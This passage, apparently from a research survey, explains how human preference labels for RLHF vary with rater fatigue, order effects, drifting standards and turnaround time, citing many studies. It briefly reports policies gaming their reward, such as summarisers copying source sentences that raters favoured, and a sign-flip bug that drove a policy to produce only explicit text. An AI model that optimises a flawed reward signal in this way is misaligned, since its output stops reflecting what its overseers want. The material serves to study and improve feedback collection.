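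The study may have found no effect on accuracy because people weren't tired enough to become less accurate, or because 30 people per group were too few to detect a small improvement. In live collection, keeping people longer is useful even without a gain in accuracy, because it prevents the rater pool from changing. It also means that the people who stay provide more of the labels.

### Order effects

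The order in which raters see items can change their judgements even when the raters are fresh. Broukhim and colleagues showed raters pairs of answers, one answer after the other, and the second answer scored about 2.6 points higher on average. Reversing the order for half the raters cancels out this effect in the overall average, but it doesn't correct individual labels, and most pairs in live collection get only one label.

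Earlier items can also affect how raters score later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. This is one person's observation, but other researchers have reported order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Asking raters to compare two answers offers some protection, because even if a run of brilliant answers makes both look poor, the rater can still tell which is better.

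Order effects can look like fatigue if the material changes during a session. For example, if raters work from easy prompts to hard ones, as they did for Llama 2, agreement could fall towards the end because the later choices are closer. Random order avoids this. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a stylistic habit in research papers in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One person gave the same label both times for 61 of the repeats, and the other did so for 67. The share of examples that one rater labelled "annoying" became steady after the first fifth of the work. The other rater's share stayed flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days.

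Most of this randomisation is impossible in live conversations because each message depends on the one before. An interface can still randomise which answer appears on the left, and a vendor can vary the order of topics.

### Distress that many raters share

Lapses and most shortcuts differ from one rater to the next, so comparing raters exposes some of them. This comparison might miss the effects of emotional strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained distress could change many raters' preferences in the same direction. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no findings.

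Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways raters could become distressed. A rater might compare answers to prompts about abuse or suicide all day, or might start ordinary preference work after labelling violent material for a safety project at the same vendor. In either case, they expect distressed raters to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate their feelings without conditions, and put off practical advice. Colleagues who have spent the week on the same material would tend to make the same choices. If every rater's preference for the comforting answer rose from 50% to 70%, agreement between raters would rise from 50% to 58%, and the quality check would show an improvement.

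The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. The documented psychological harm comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little public information about how often preference raters see similar material. The effect could also be the opposite of the one predicted, because people who read about crises all day might become numb to them and start to prefer brisk, practical answers.

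Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, of which only one is about raters: the longer a person's total exposure to distressing content, the more they should prefer unconditionally validating answers. The others concern trained models:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions should differ most on those emotional prompts.
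- When a user is in distress, an affected model should offer much more validation for each piece of redirection, such as a coping strategy or a suggestion to seek help.
- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, it should lean towards supportive conversation over a formulaic refusal.

The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 of each of four kinds, and collect at least five answers to each prompt. Software would then measure features such as how early the first validating remark appears. A pilot would test these measurements on three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training.

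The pilot can't test the hypothesis, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, because GPT-4o rather than human workers rated the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3. Even in a model trained on human labels, a comforting style wouldn't show what caused it, because the company may have wanted a warm product.

Only vendors and developers have the records needed to test the prediction about raters, which show who made each choice, when, and what that person had seen beforehand. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. If preferences drifted with exposure, the cause would still be uncertain, because people who can tolerate distressing work may stay longer and have different preferences from those who leave.

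An experiment could separate the two. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because of the risk of harm. A vendor that already assigns both neutral and distressing material could randomly choose which raters do the distressing material first, then have everyone compare the same answers at midday. This would avoid adding to anyone's exposure.

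## How raters' standards shift between rounds

Rater drift is a change over time in how the same rater judges the same items. Even a rater who stays alert all day can judge more harshly in week ten than in week one. Drift is hard to notice in live collection because the items change too. If average scores fall between two rounds, the new policy may be worse, the prompts may be harder, the raters may be different people, or the same raters may have started to expect more. The average alone can't show which of these happened, a difficulty statisticians call an identification problem.

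Zhang and Esposito's formula for the AI interviewer treated each reviewer's severity as constant. If severity can change, the formula needs another term:

change in average score = change in the model + Σ (new share - old share) × old severity + Σ new share × (new severity - old severity) + noise

If every rater becomes harsher by 0.1, the last sum is -0.1 whatever their shares of the work, and the average falls exactly as if the model had become 0.1 worse. Comparing the raters with one another doesn't reveal the shift, because they all moved together. If both of the interview reviewers had become harsher by 0.05 standard deviations a month, the agent's true improvement would have been about 0.15 a month instead of 0.10. To measure such a shift, a developer needs anchor items, which are prompts and answers that raters judge again, unchanged, in later rounds.

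### Near-ties in Llama 2

Over Llama 2's 14 weekly batches, raters called one answer "significantly better" less and less often, and increasingly chose "negligibly better" or said they were unsure. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's improvement, which meant raters more often had to choose between two equally good answers. The models did improve, so this is probably at least part of the explanation.

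But the figures would look the same if raters had become harder to impress. Suppose the differences in quality between paired answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raters choose "significantly better" when the difference is above 1.5 and "negligibly better" when it is below 0.3. They would use the strongest label for 13.4% of pairs and the weakest for 23.6%. If a better policy shrinks every difference by a sixth, the shares become 7.2% and 28.1%. The same shift occurs if the answers stay the same and raters raise both cut-offs by a fifth, to 1.8 and 0.36.

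Unlike the share of answers given each rating, agreement between raters could show whether answers have become closer in quality or raters have only moved their cut-offs. Raters disagree more often about which answer is better in the first case, but agree as often as before in the second.

Other things changed during those 14 weeks. Meta added new raters, and the existing ones became more practised. The average answer grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last. The average example, which includes the conversation so far, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, so raters had nearly twice as much to read.

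The prompts also got harder, as Meta had intended, and a reward model gave lower and lower scores to answers to prompts from newer batches. Harder prompts could have moved the figures either way, since they can make the difference between two answers clearer or make both answers poor. The scale had no option for rejecting both answers, so a rater who disliked both would probably have chosen the "negligibly better" or unsure category. That category may therefore contain both pairs of excellent answers and pairs of poor ones, and rising standards would add more pairs that raters considered poor.

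### A year of votes on unchanged models

Researchers can separate drift in raters' standards from changes in the model only if people keep judging models that stay the same. This happened almost by accident on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names. Many of the models never changed, because their makers had published them as fixed, dated versions or released their weights. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of such models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

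They describe a vote with three quantities: the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, q_A and q_B, and a threshold r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. If max(q_A, q_B) < r, the voter rejects both answers. Otherwise, the voter picks the better one. Suppose someone gives the cold-water answer 6 out of 10 and the hot-wash answer 3. With a threshold of 5, they vote for the cold-water answer. With a threshold of 7, they vote "both are bad", although they still think cold water is the better advice.

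Even when the two models stay the same, rejections can rise because voters raise their threshold, because they look more closely and notice more flaws, or because an outside factor, such as harder prompts, makes the answers worse. Chen and colleagues count both a higher threshold and closer scrutiny as voters becoming pickier, since they can't distinguish the two from the votes.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose between those periods in all 14 pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

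A change in who was voting can't explain all of this. Among the 24,508 voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote for each month later they arrived. They may have brought higher standards from using other AI models, but they may also have been different kinds of people from earlier arrivals.

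The researchers also checked whether voters became harsher just after seeing a strong model. They found no such effect, and in one version of the analysis voters were very slightly more lenient. The drift therefore looks more like a slow change in expectations than a reaction to the last answer.

### Why comparisons held steady

Voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month). The margin of error allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the roughly seven months of 2024 data, while rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points. The share of ties stayed the same, so voters were rejecting both answers in cases where they would once have picked a winner.

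The 2023 data are less consistent. In the first months, when few people voted, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level. From December 2023, it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level.

The threshold model alone doesn't predict a flat share. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of 80 votes on ordinary prompts and 50% of 20 votes on prompts that neither model answers well, which is 66% overall. If voters start rejecting both answers to the difficult prompts, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes rises to 70%, even though nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues base their prediction on a long-standing theory in psychology that people need an internal standard to judge whether an answer is acceptable, but not to choose the better of two answers.

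Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, also found stable comparisons on Chatbot Arena. For pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner, Lee compared the margin after the first 50 votes with the final margin. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the pairs stayed in the same order. If the final margins include the first 50 votes, that overlap may explain some of the correlation. Lee also left out ties and measured time in votes instead of months, so the result doesn't show whether voters' idea of an acceptable answer changed, or how long the margins would stay stable.

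### How far the Arena result applies to training

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in rejections. The rise was still 1.63 points a month after they controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and 1.30 for easy, single-message prompts in English. A fixed model can also behave differently if the company running it changes a setting, but that would often change the length of its answers, and the rise was still 1.16 points a month for pairs of models whose answer lengths stayed stable. Changes to the website didn't explain the trend either. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and all but one were statistically significant. However, the public data contain no prompt text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

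The voters were volunteers interested in comparing AI. The site identified them by network address, so it could count a whole household or office as one voter, or one person as several.

If paid raters drifted at the same speed, their rejection rate for unchanged answers would rise by about 2.4 points over a six-week contract and 5.5 points over Llama 2's 14 weeks. Whether they do is unknown. Written instructions might keep their standards steadier, but paid raters also read far more answers than a typical volunteer, which might make their standards shift faster.

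Rising standards can also hide real progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A developer who watched only the rejection rate would have concluded that the models hadn't improved.

### Judging the same item twice

Arena voters wrote new prompts each time, so even the unchanged models gave them new answers. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) instead had 63 researchers at Duke University score the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. In each round, the participants also scored six AI-generated ideas.

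The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.12 to 1.01. If the rise was real, these raters became more lenient, the opposite of what happened on Chatbot Arena.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.59, using the version that counts a general shift in scores as disagreement. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. Much of one rater's apparent drift between rounds may therefore be random inconsistency. That is a smaller problem for training than a shift shared by all the raters, because it averages out over thousands of labels.

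*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also found inconsistency in two public datasets, where it counted cases in which the same person's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. Some of those differences may have been justified, since the prompts weren't identical.

The Duke participants had also scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall score. These weights were stable between rounds. This is encouraging for preference labels, because a rater who becomes more lenient about everything will usually still choose the same answer, but a change in priorities, such as caring more about clarity, could change the choice.

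The researchers then tuned an AI evaluator to match the first round's scores and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The chosen ideas seemed to do better, but the gain disappeared once the researchers corrected for the change in the repeated idea's scores. A shift in raters' standards can evidently look like improvement. The experiment is weaker evidence that the chosen ideas were no better, because the correction relied on one noisy score per person in each round, and nearly half the ideas appeared in both rounds.

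In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one person's "annoying" labels jumped, which may be a smaller case of drift. The study also measured a difference between kinds of example and detected no change in that difference between batches. On the 80 hidden repeats, this person changed two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few to confirm drift.

Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, also found relative judgements to be stable. Experts arranged statements on a canvas by how similar they seemed, and were highly consistent when statements came up again. The experts did all of this in a single session, so the result can't rule out drift over weeks.

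Raters' tastes can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. They named events they had planned, such as a new experience in the coming fortnight, and for each event rated six preferences it might affect. About two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Participants had chosen these preferences because they might change, and some of the movement was probably noise, so the figure is likely to be much higher than it would be for judgements of chatbot answers.

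There appears to be no published study in which paid raters judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again over weeks or months of live collection. The closest evidence comes from the ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and covers only three days.

### What exam marking shows

Exam boards have dealt with shifting standards for decades. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes between markers who gradually depart from agreed criteria within a session and those who apply the criteria differently in different sessions.

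Markers drift in different ways. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) studied the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam. Some markers became more or less accurate as the scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale. For example, a marker who stops giving very high and very low scores could keep the same average while telling students apart less well.

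These changes may have little effect on final results. According to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, mathematics scoring was fairly stable from one sitting to the next. Markers became slightly harsher on short English answers, while on essays they became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student was less than one point, on tests whose scales were between 432 and 582 points wide. Measurement Inc. is in the scoring business, so it has an interest in this result. Drift on one question also matters less when a student's score combines many questions. Still, the finding suggests that large scoring programmes can keep standards fairly steady.

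*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) studied the people who marked a national exam in English as a foreign language between 2002 and 2014. Their severity and consistency weren't stable, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict either from one sitting to the next. A developer who measures a rater's severity in one round therefore can't safely assume it will be the same in the next.

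Rescoring students' old papers is one way to isolate a change in raters' severity. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes this method for a statewide reading and writing test. Because the papers are the same, any consistent difference between the old and new scores comes from the scoring, not the students.

### When the instructions change

Sometimes raters change their standards because the developer asked them to. This can happen during the calibration weeks of a contract, or later, as when Meta revised its rating questions to cover new product features. Such changes can improve the new labels but make them inconsistent with the old ones.

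A change in instructions, like a change of raters, takes effect slowly if the developer pools old and new labels. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two correct answers 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time once the developer tells them to favour brevity. After three rounds under the old instructions, it takes three rounds of the same size under the new ones before the shorter answer is preferred in even half of the pooled labels.

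Asking for comparisons doesn't protect against this kind of change, because the new instructions alter which answer counts as better. The effect can be large in principle. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, reward models fitted to Anthropic's helpfulness labels often ranked answers to jailbreak prompts differently from reward models fitted to its harmlessness labels. However, the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions had opposite aims, and a mid-project revision would usually be a much smaller change. No published experiment seems to measure how such a revision affects preference labels or the resulting policy.

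### Criteria that raters discover as they work

Raters can also change their criteria without new instructions. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs and compare those checks with their own grades. Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs users had seen.

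Raters have many chances to discover new criteria during live collection, because each new policy may have new habits. Suppose the policy learns to open every answer with a sentence of sympathy. A rater may like this at first but find it irritating after seeing it two hundred times. The rater then penalizes something they used to reward, even though their written instructions haven't changed.

A change in how much weight a rater gives each quality can reverse a choice. Suppose a rater gives a blunt answer 9 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and a friendlier answer 6 for accuracy and 9 for warmth. If accuracy counts for 70% of the overall score, the blunt answer wins by 7.5 to 6.9. If the two qualities count equally, the friendlier answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Raising the threshold for an acceptable answer would not change the order in either case.

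Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira studied people setting up evaluations, who were free to decide what they wanted. Paid raters with detailed instructions may have less room to develop new criteria. But no instructions cover every behavior a future policy might learn, so raters probably have to fill some gaps themselves.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's skill

People also judge a learner's behaviour against what they have come to expect from it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had MTurk workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two runs it behaved that way. In the third run, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

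Workers gave feedback after each step on a scale from -50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The first step of the third run was the same for all of them. Workers who had been training a bad dog, for whom the step was an improvement, gave it an average of 9.8. It was not an improvement for the others, and the average was -18.3 among those with an alright dog and -10.8 among those with a good dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

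A(a) = Q(a) - V

Here Q(a) is the value of an action and V is the average value of what the learner currently does. An answer worth 6 gets +2 from a rater who is used to answers worth 4, and -1 from a rater who is used to answers worth 7. When the same rater compares two answers, their expectations cancel out:

(Q_A - V) - (Q_B - V) = Q_A - Q_B

Raters aren't wrong to shift their standards as the model changes, and their scores can help it learn by showing which direction to move in. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that treats each score as feedback on the current policy, and showed that it converges to at least a local optimum. Pooling scores from different rounds causes problems when a developer treats them as if they shared the same baseline.

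The dog's trainers reacted to only two earlier runs, whereas Arena voters didn't become harsher after seeing a strong model. This may be because the trainers watched a single learner, while the voters saw unrelated, anonymous models. Raters in live collection may be more like the trainers, because they see versions of the same model for weeks. Bai and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's raters had come to expect better answers, but didn't measure this.

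### Which labels are most exposed

A general rise in raters' standards affects ratings of single answers the most, because every score can fall even if the answers haven't changed. It also affects flags for whether an answer is acceptable, but mainly for borderline answers, because stricter raters will still accept an excellent answer and reject a terrible one.

Safety verdicts work the same way, and they can directly affect training. Llama 2's raters marked whether each answer was safe as well as which they preferred. Both answers were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Touvron and colleagues trained the safety reward model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones as well as to rank them. This raised the share of unsafe answers it caught at a fixed cut-off from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy at ranking pairs rose only from 63.7% to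 64.5%. If raters' idea of "unsafe" had changed between the first and last batches, the model would have learned a blend of the two standards. There is no public evidence on whether this happened.

Ratings of how strongly someone prefers an answer fall in between, because the rater is comparing two answers but still has to decide how big a difference counts as "significant". Anthropic and Meta both discarded pairs with weak preferences, so drift in these ratings can affect training even if every choice stays the same. In the bell-curve example, raising the cut-offs by a fifth would increase the discarded share from 23.6% to 28.1%.

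Shifting standards affect plain choices between two answers the least, because a rater who becomes stricter is stricter about both answers. The Arena votes from 2024 are the best evidence for this. Choices can still change when raters get new instructions, discover a new criterion or give an old one more weight, and the Arena data can't show how often that happens among paid raters.

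## Turnaround time and ageing labels

Turnaround time is the delay between a model producing an answer and the resulting label affecting training. By the end of that delay, the model may no longer typically give answers like the ones the rater compared, which makes the label stale. This can happen even though raters' choices between two answers stay fairly steady as their standards change.

A stale label is still correct, but it is less useful for the comparisons the reward model now has to make. Once the policy has stopped suggesting hot washes for a wool jumper, a label that prefers cold water to a hot wash is little help in choosing between two sensible cold-water answers.

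Policies can change a lot during training. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow* that answers from Anthropic's early assistant became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times more likely than they had been under the starting model. In a 200-token answer, each token only has to become 13% more likely to produce a change that large.

### Where the time goes

The delay has five parts: queueing, judging, checking, delivery and refitting. Judging is usually the shortest. Suppose a model writes two answers on Monday morning. They wait an hour for a free rater, who spends two minutes comparing them. The vendor finishes its checks on Wednesday and delivers the label on Friday with the rest of the week's batch. The developer refits the reward model over the weekend and starts training the policy against it on Monday, a week after the model wrote the answers.

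Hiring more raters shortens the time spent labelling, but not the time needed for checking, delivery and refitting. A group of 20 raters who each make 30 comparisons an hour supplies 600 labels an hour. They need about 6.4 minutes for 64 labels and about 43 working hours, or just over five eight-hour days, for 25,600. Doubling the group halves both times, if the vendor can find the people at short notice.

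Suppose one of the 20 raters clicks without reading, and the vendor notices after five eight-hour days. By then the group has made 24,000 labels, 1,200 of them (5%) from the careless rater. A developer that waits for all 25,600 labels before refitting can still delete the bad ones, but one that updates its models after every 64 labels has already used them over the course of 375 updates.

A long turnaround makes labels stale only if the policy keeps changing in the meantime. The developer can pause training until the labels arrive, which keeps them fresh but leaves expensive computers idle. The labels still age from when training resumes until the next refit.

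### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues built the precursor of today's live systems in 2017, and their feedback loop was very fast. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each one or two seconds long, which is far less time than it takes to compare two chatbot answers. A whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The researchers roughly halved the number of labels they requested per step each time the training time doubled, so each doubling brought about the same number of new labels. This gave the reward model a good start while saving some labels for situations the policy reached later.

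The contractors worked at uneven speeds and didn't keep exactly to this schedule. One contractor departed from it on a task with a simulated hopping robot, which made progress on that task irregular. In most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only matched 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues thought the cause might be mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, or the uneven pace, which can bunch the labels in a narrow part of the game. They didn't test these explanations separately, and they ran each human-label experiment only once. Irregular delays could plausibly do harm even when the average delay is short.

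### OpenAI's loop for text

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tried continuous collection on four language tasks, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a positive style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

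A formula set the number of labels the system had to have before trial n of the policy's two million training trials:

l(n) = N₀ + (N - N₀)(1 - (1 - n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, and N is the total. If N is 60,000, as in the largest summarization runs, and N₀ is, say, 10,000, the system needs 47,500 labels by the halfway point, and the last 1,000 labels cover the final 14% of the trials. Like Christiano and colleagues, the team had people do most of the labeling early.

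Training paused if the labels fell behind this schedule. To make pauses rarer, the system kept at least 1,000 queries outstanding so that raters always had work. However, answers could age in this queue. In the example, at the start of training, the policy could run about 20,000 trials between when a label was requested and when it was due. By the halfway point, labels were due less often, so the same 1,000 queries covered about 41,000 trials.

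The system fitted a reward model before the first trial and refitted it 19 times at even intervals, roughly every 2,500 labels in the example. Each time, it started a new reward model from the original language model and trained it on all the labels so far. Labels were collected continuously, but one that arrived just after a refit had no effect until about 2,500 more had come in.

Fresh labels made little or no difference on the style tasks. When raters compared a policy trained on 5,000 labels collected online with one trained on 5,000 collected offline, they preferred the online policy 50% of the time for positive text and 52% for descriptive text. Online collection did better on summaries. For TL;DR, raters preferred the online policy 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. The table's figure comes from a test on 1,024 posts with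 three raters each, and the same test on news articles gave 65%.

These results are only moderate evidence for continuous collection, since training runs can vary a good deal and are expensive to repeat with human raters. On TL;DR, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 online labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and there is no obvious reason why doubling the labels would make a policy worse.

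### Summaries that copied

The policies trained on 60,000 online labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of TL;DR cases and 84% of news cases. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policies' summaries in 55% of TL;DR cases and 60% of news cases.

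Copying had the advantage of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the copying policies' summaries were accurate, compared with 6 in each dataset for the starting model. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. The researchers also suspected that some raters just looked for copied text, which is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate. They said they had failed to detect and penalize this behaviour because the online setting made quality control harder.

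This also weakens the evidence that fresh labels improved the summaries. Raters from the same vendor supplied the training labels and judged the finished policies, which Ziegler and colleagues themselves called "perilous". If the raters favoured copied sentences, a policy that closely followed their choices would learn to copy, and they would then prefer its summaries. But the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate, so the raters may also have had good reasons for their choice.

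### Why OpenAI turned to batches

Scale AI, the vendor, had to change its usual quality checks to return labels so quickly. It mixed in gold questions, on which several trusted raters had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The gold questions used answers from the starting model, so they looked like the rest of the work at first, but raters could have told them apart as training changed the model's answers. A rater who noticed could have been careful only on the gold questions, though there is no evidence that anyone did this.

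The checks also ran during training, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from some of that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run finished, sometimes well after.

The speed of the loop created other problems. Combining collection, reward modelling and policy training in one system made the software complicated, and a bug in any part could break the whole run. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy still wrote fluent text, but it was now being trained to produce what raters liked least. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training was over. They suggested giving raters something like the cord in Toyota's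 factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

Ziegler and colleagues decided that in future they would collect labels in batched rounds and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained. Each batch could then take much longer to come back, leaving time for checks, and the researchers could work on one part of the system at a time. They also cited an earlier dialogue-system simulation in which batched and online training did about equally well.

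### Google DeepMind's comparison

The most striking recent case for fast updates is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It compared four ways of collecting labels for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

- **Offline:** every comparison used answers from the starting model.
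- **Periodic:** after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, they trained a new reward model and policy from scratch on all the labels so far, and used the new policy to write the next answers.
- **Online:** they adjusted the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64.
- **Uncertainty-guided:** they updated the models as in the online method, but also chose which two answers to compare.

Each method's score was how often its trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The uncertainty-guided method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000.

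Fresh answers don't account for all of this tenfold saving, because the winning method also picked more informative pairs. It generated 16 answers to each prompt and used 100 small networks on top of the reward model to predict which answer would win in every possible pair. It then sent the pair with the most varied predictions for labelling. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would teach the model almost nothing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

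The online method also generated 16 answers but picked two at random, so comparing it with the uncertainty-guided method gives a fairly clean measure of the gain from choosing pairs. Their scoring networks also differed slightly, but the more complex kind didn't improve the other methods. The cleanest comparison for the gain from freshness is between offline and periodic collection, which used the same training rules and sampled answers in the same way. Periodic collection did much better, but it wouldn't yet have made its first update at 20,000 labels, so its policy up to that point would be the same as the offline one.

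The step from periodic to online collection is harder to interpret because the training method changed too. For example, the online version added a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy. Without this "affirmative nudge", online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and well-chosen pairs each greatly reduce the number of labels needed. That seems right, but the tenfold figure measures their combined effect.

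Choosing uncertain pairs doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder version, with three reward models, and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Simulated raters and the thousandfold claim

In the DeepMind experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced human raters. It made every choice and also evaluated the finished policies. Its responses were immediate, with no fatigue or change in standards. The experiment therefore shows how much an ideal loop could save, but not how much of that saving would remain with human raters.

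The 20 raters from the earlier example would take about 33 hours to produce 20,000 labels. In that time, the developer would have to update both models and generate new answers 313 times, or about once every 6.4 minutes. Until each new set of answers was ready, the raters would have to wait or label answers from an older policy.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels collected their way would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate w after n labels with the curve

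w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^(-b)

where a and b are constants for that method. A billion is 5,000 times as many labels as they had prompts. Small errors in the fit matter a great deal at that distance. If 20,000 guided labels match 200,000 offline ones and a million match a billion, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the guided method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million labels would match about 230 million offline ones. That would still be a huge saving, but less than a quarter of the prediction.

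### What theory adds

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why fresh answers can be valuable. Their explanation depends on coverage, which is how well a policy's answers represent those the ideal policy would write. Training on a large enough batch moves the policy closer to the ideal. Its next answers then have better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative.

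In their model, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) with fresh answers, but in proportion to 1/ε² in the worst case if all the answers come from the starting model. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes twice as many labels with fresh answers and up to a hundred times as many with answers from the starting model only.

The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that preferences don't change. It also requires each batch to exceed a minimum size, so it gives no reason to update after every few labels. Kim and colleagues describe another method that plans some of its comparisons before training and needs only two rounds. In theory, choosing pairs well can replace many rounds of fresh answers.

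Fresh answers can also be useless if the pairs are badly chosen. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good answer and two equally bad ones. For the jumper, the good answer would be cold water and the bad ones a hot wash and bleach. Some methods favour answers whose quality is still uncertain compared with a baseline. If the baseline is the cold-water answer, such a method may keep generating the hot-wash and bleach answers. Raters then compare those two again and again, which never shows how either compares with cold water.

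Li and Yan prove that one published method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this. If the range of possible scores is ten times the penalty constant β, it stays stuck for about 11,000 rounds, with one comparison per round. Always comparing new answers with the starting model's isn't a reliable remedy, because if the starting model is bad enough, the new answer nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the version just before it.

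### Keeping old labels

After several rounds, a developer has many labels on answers that the policy no longer gives. The developer can pool old and new labels, give the recent ones more weight, or discard the old ones.

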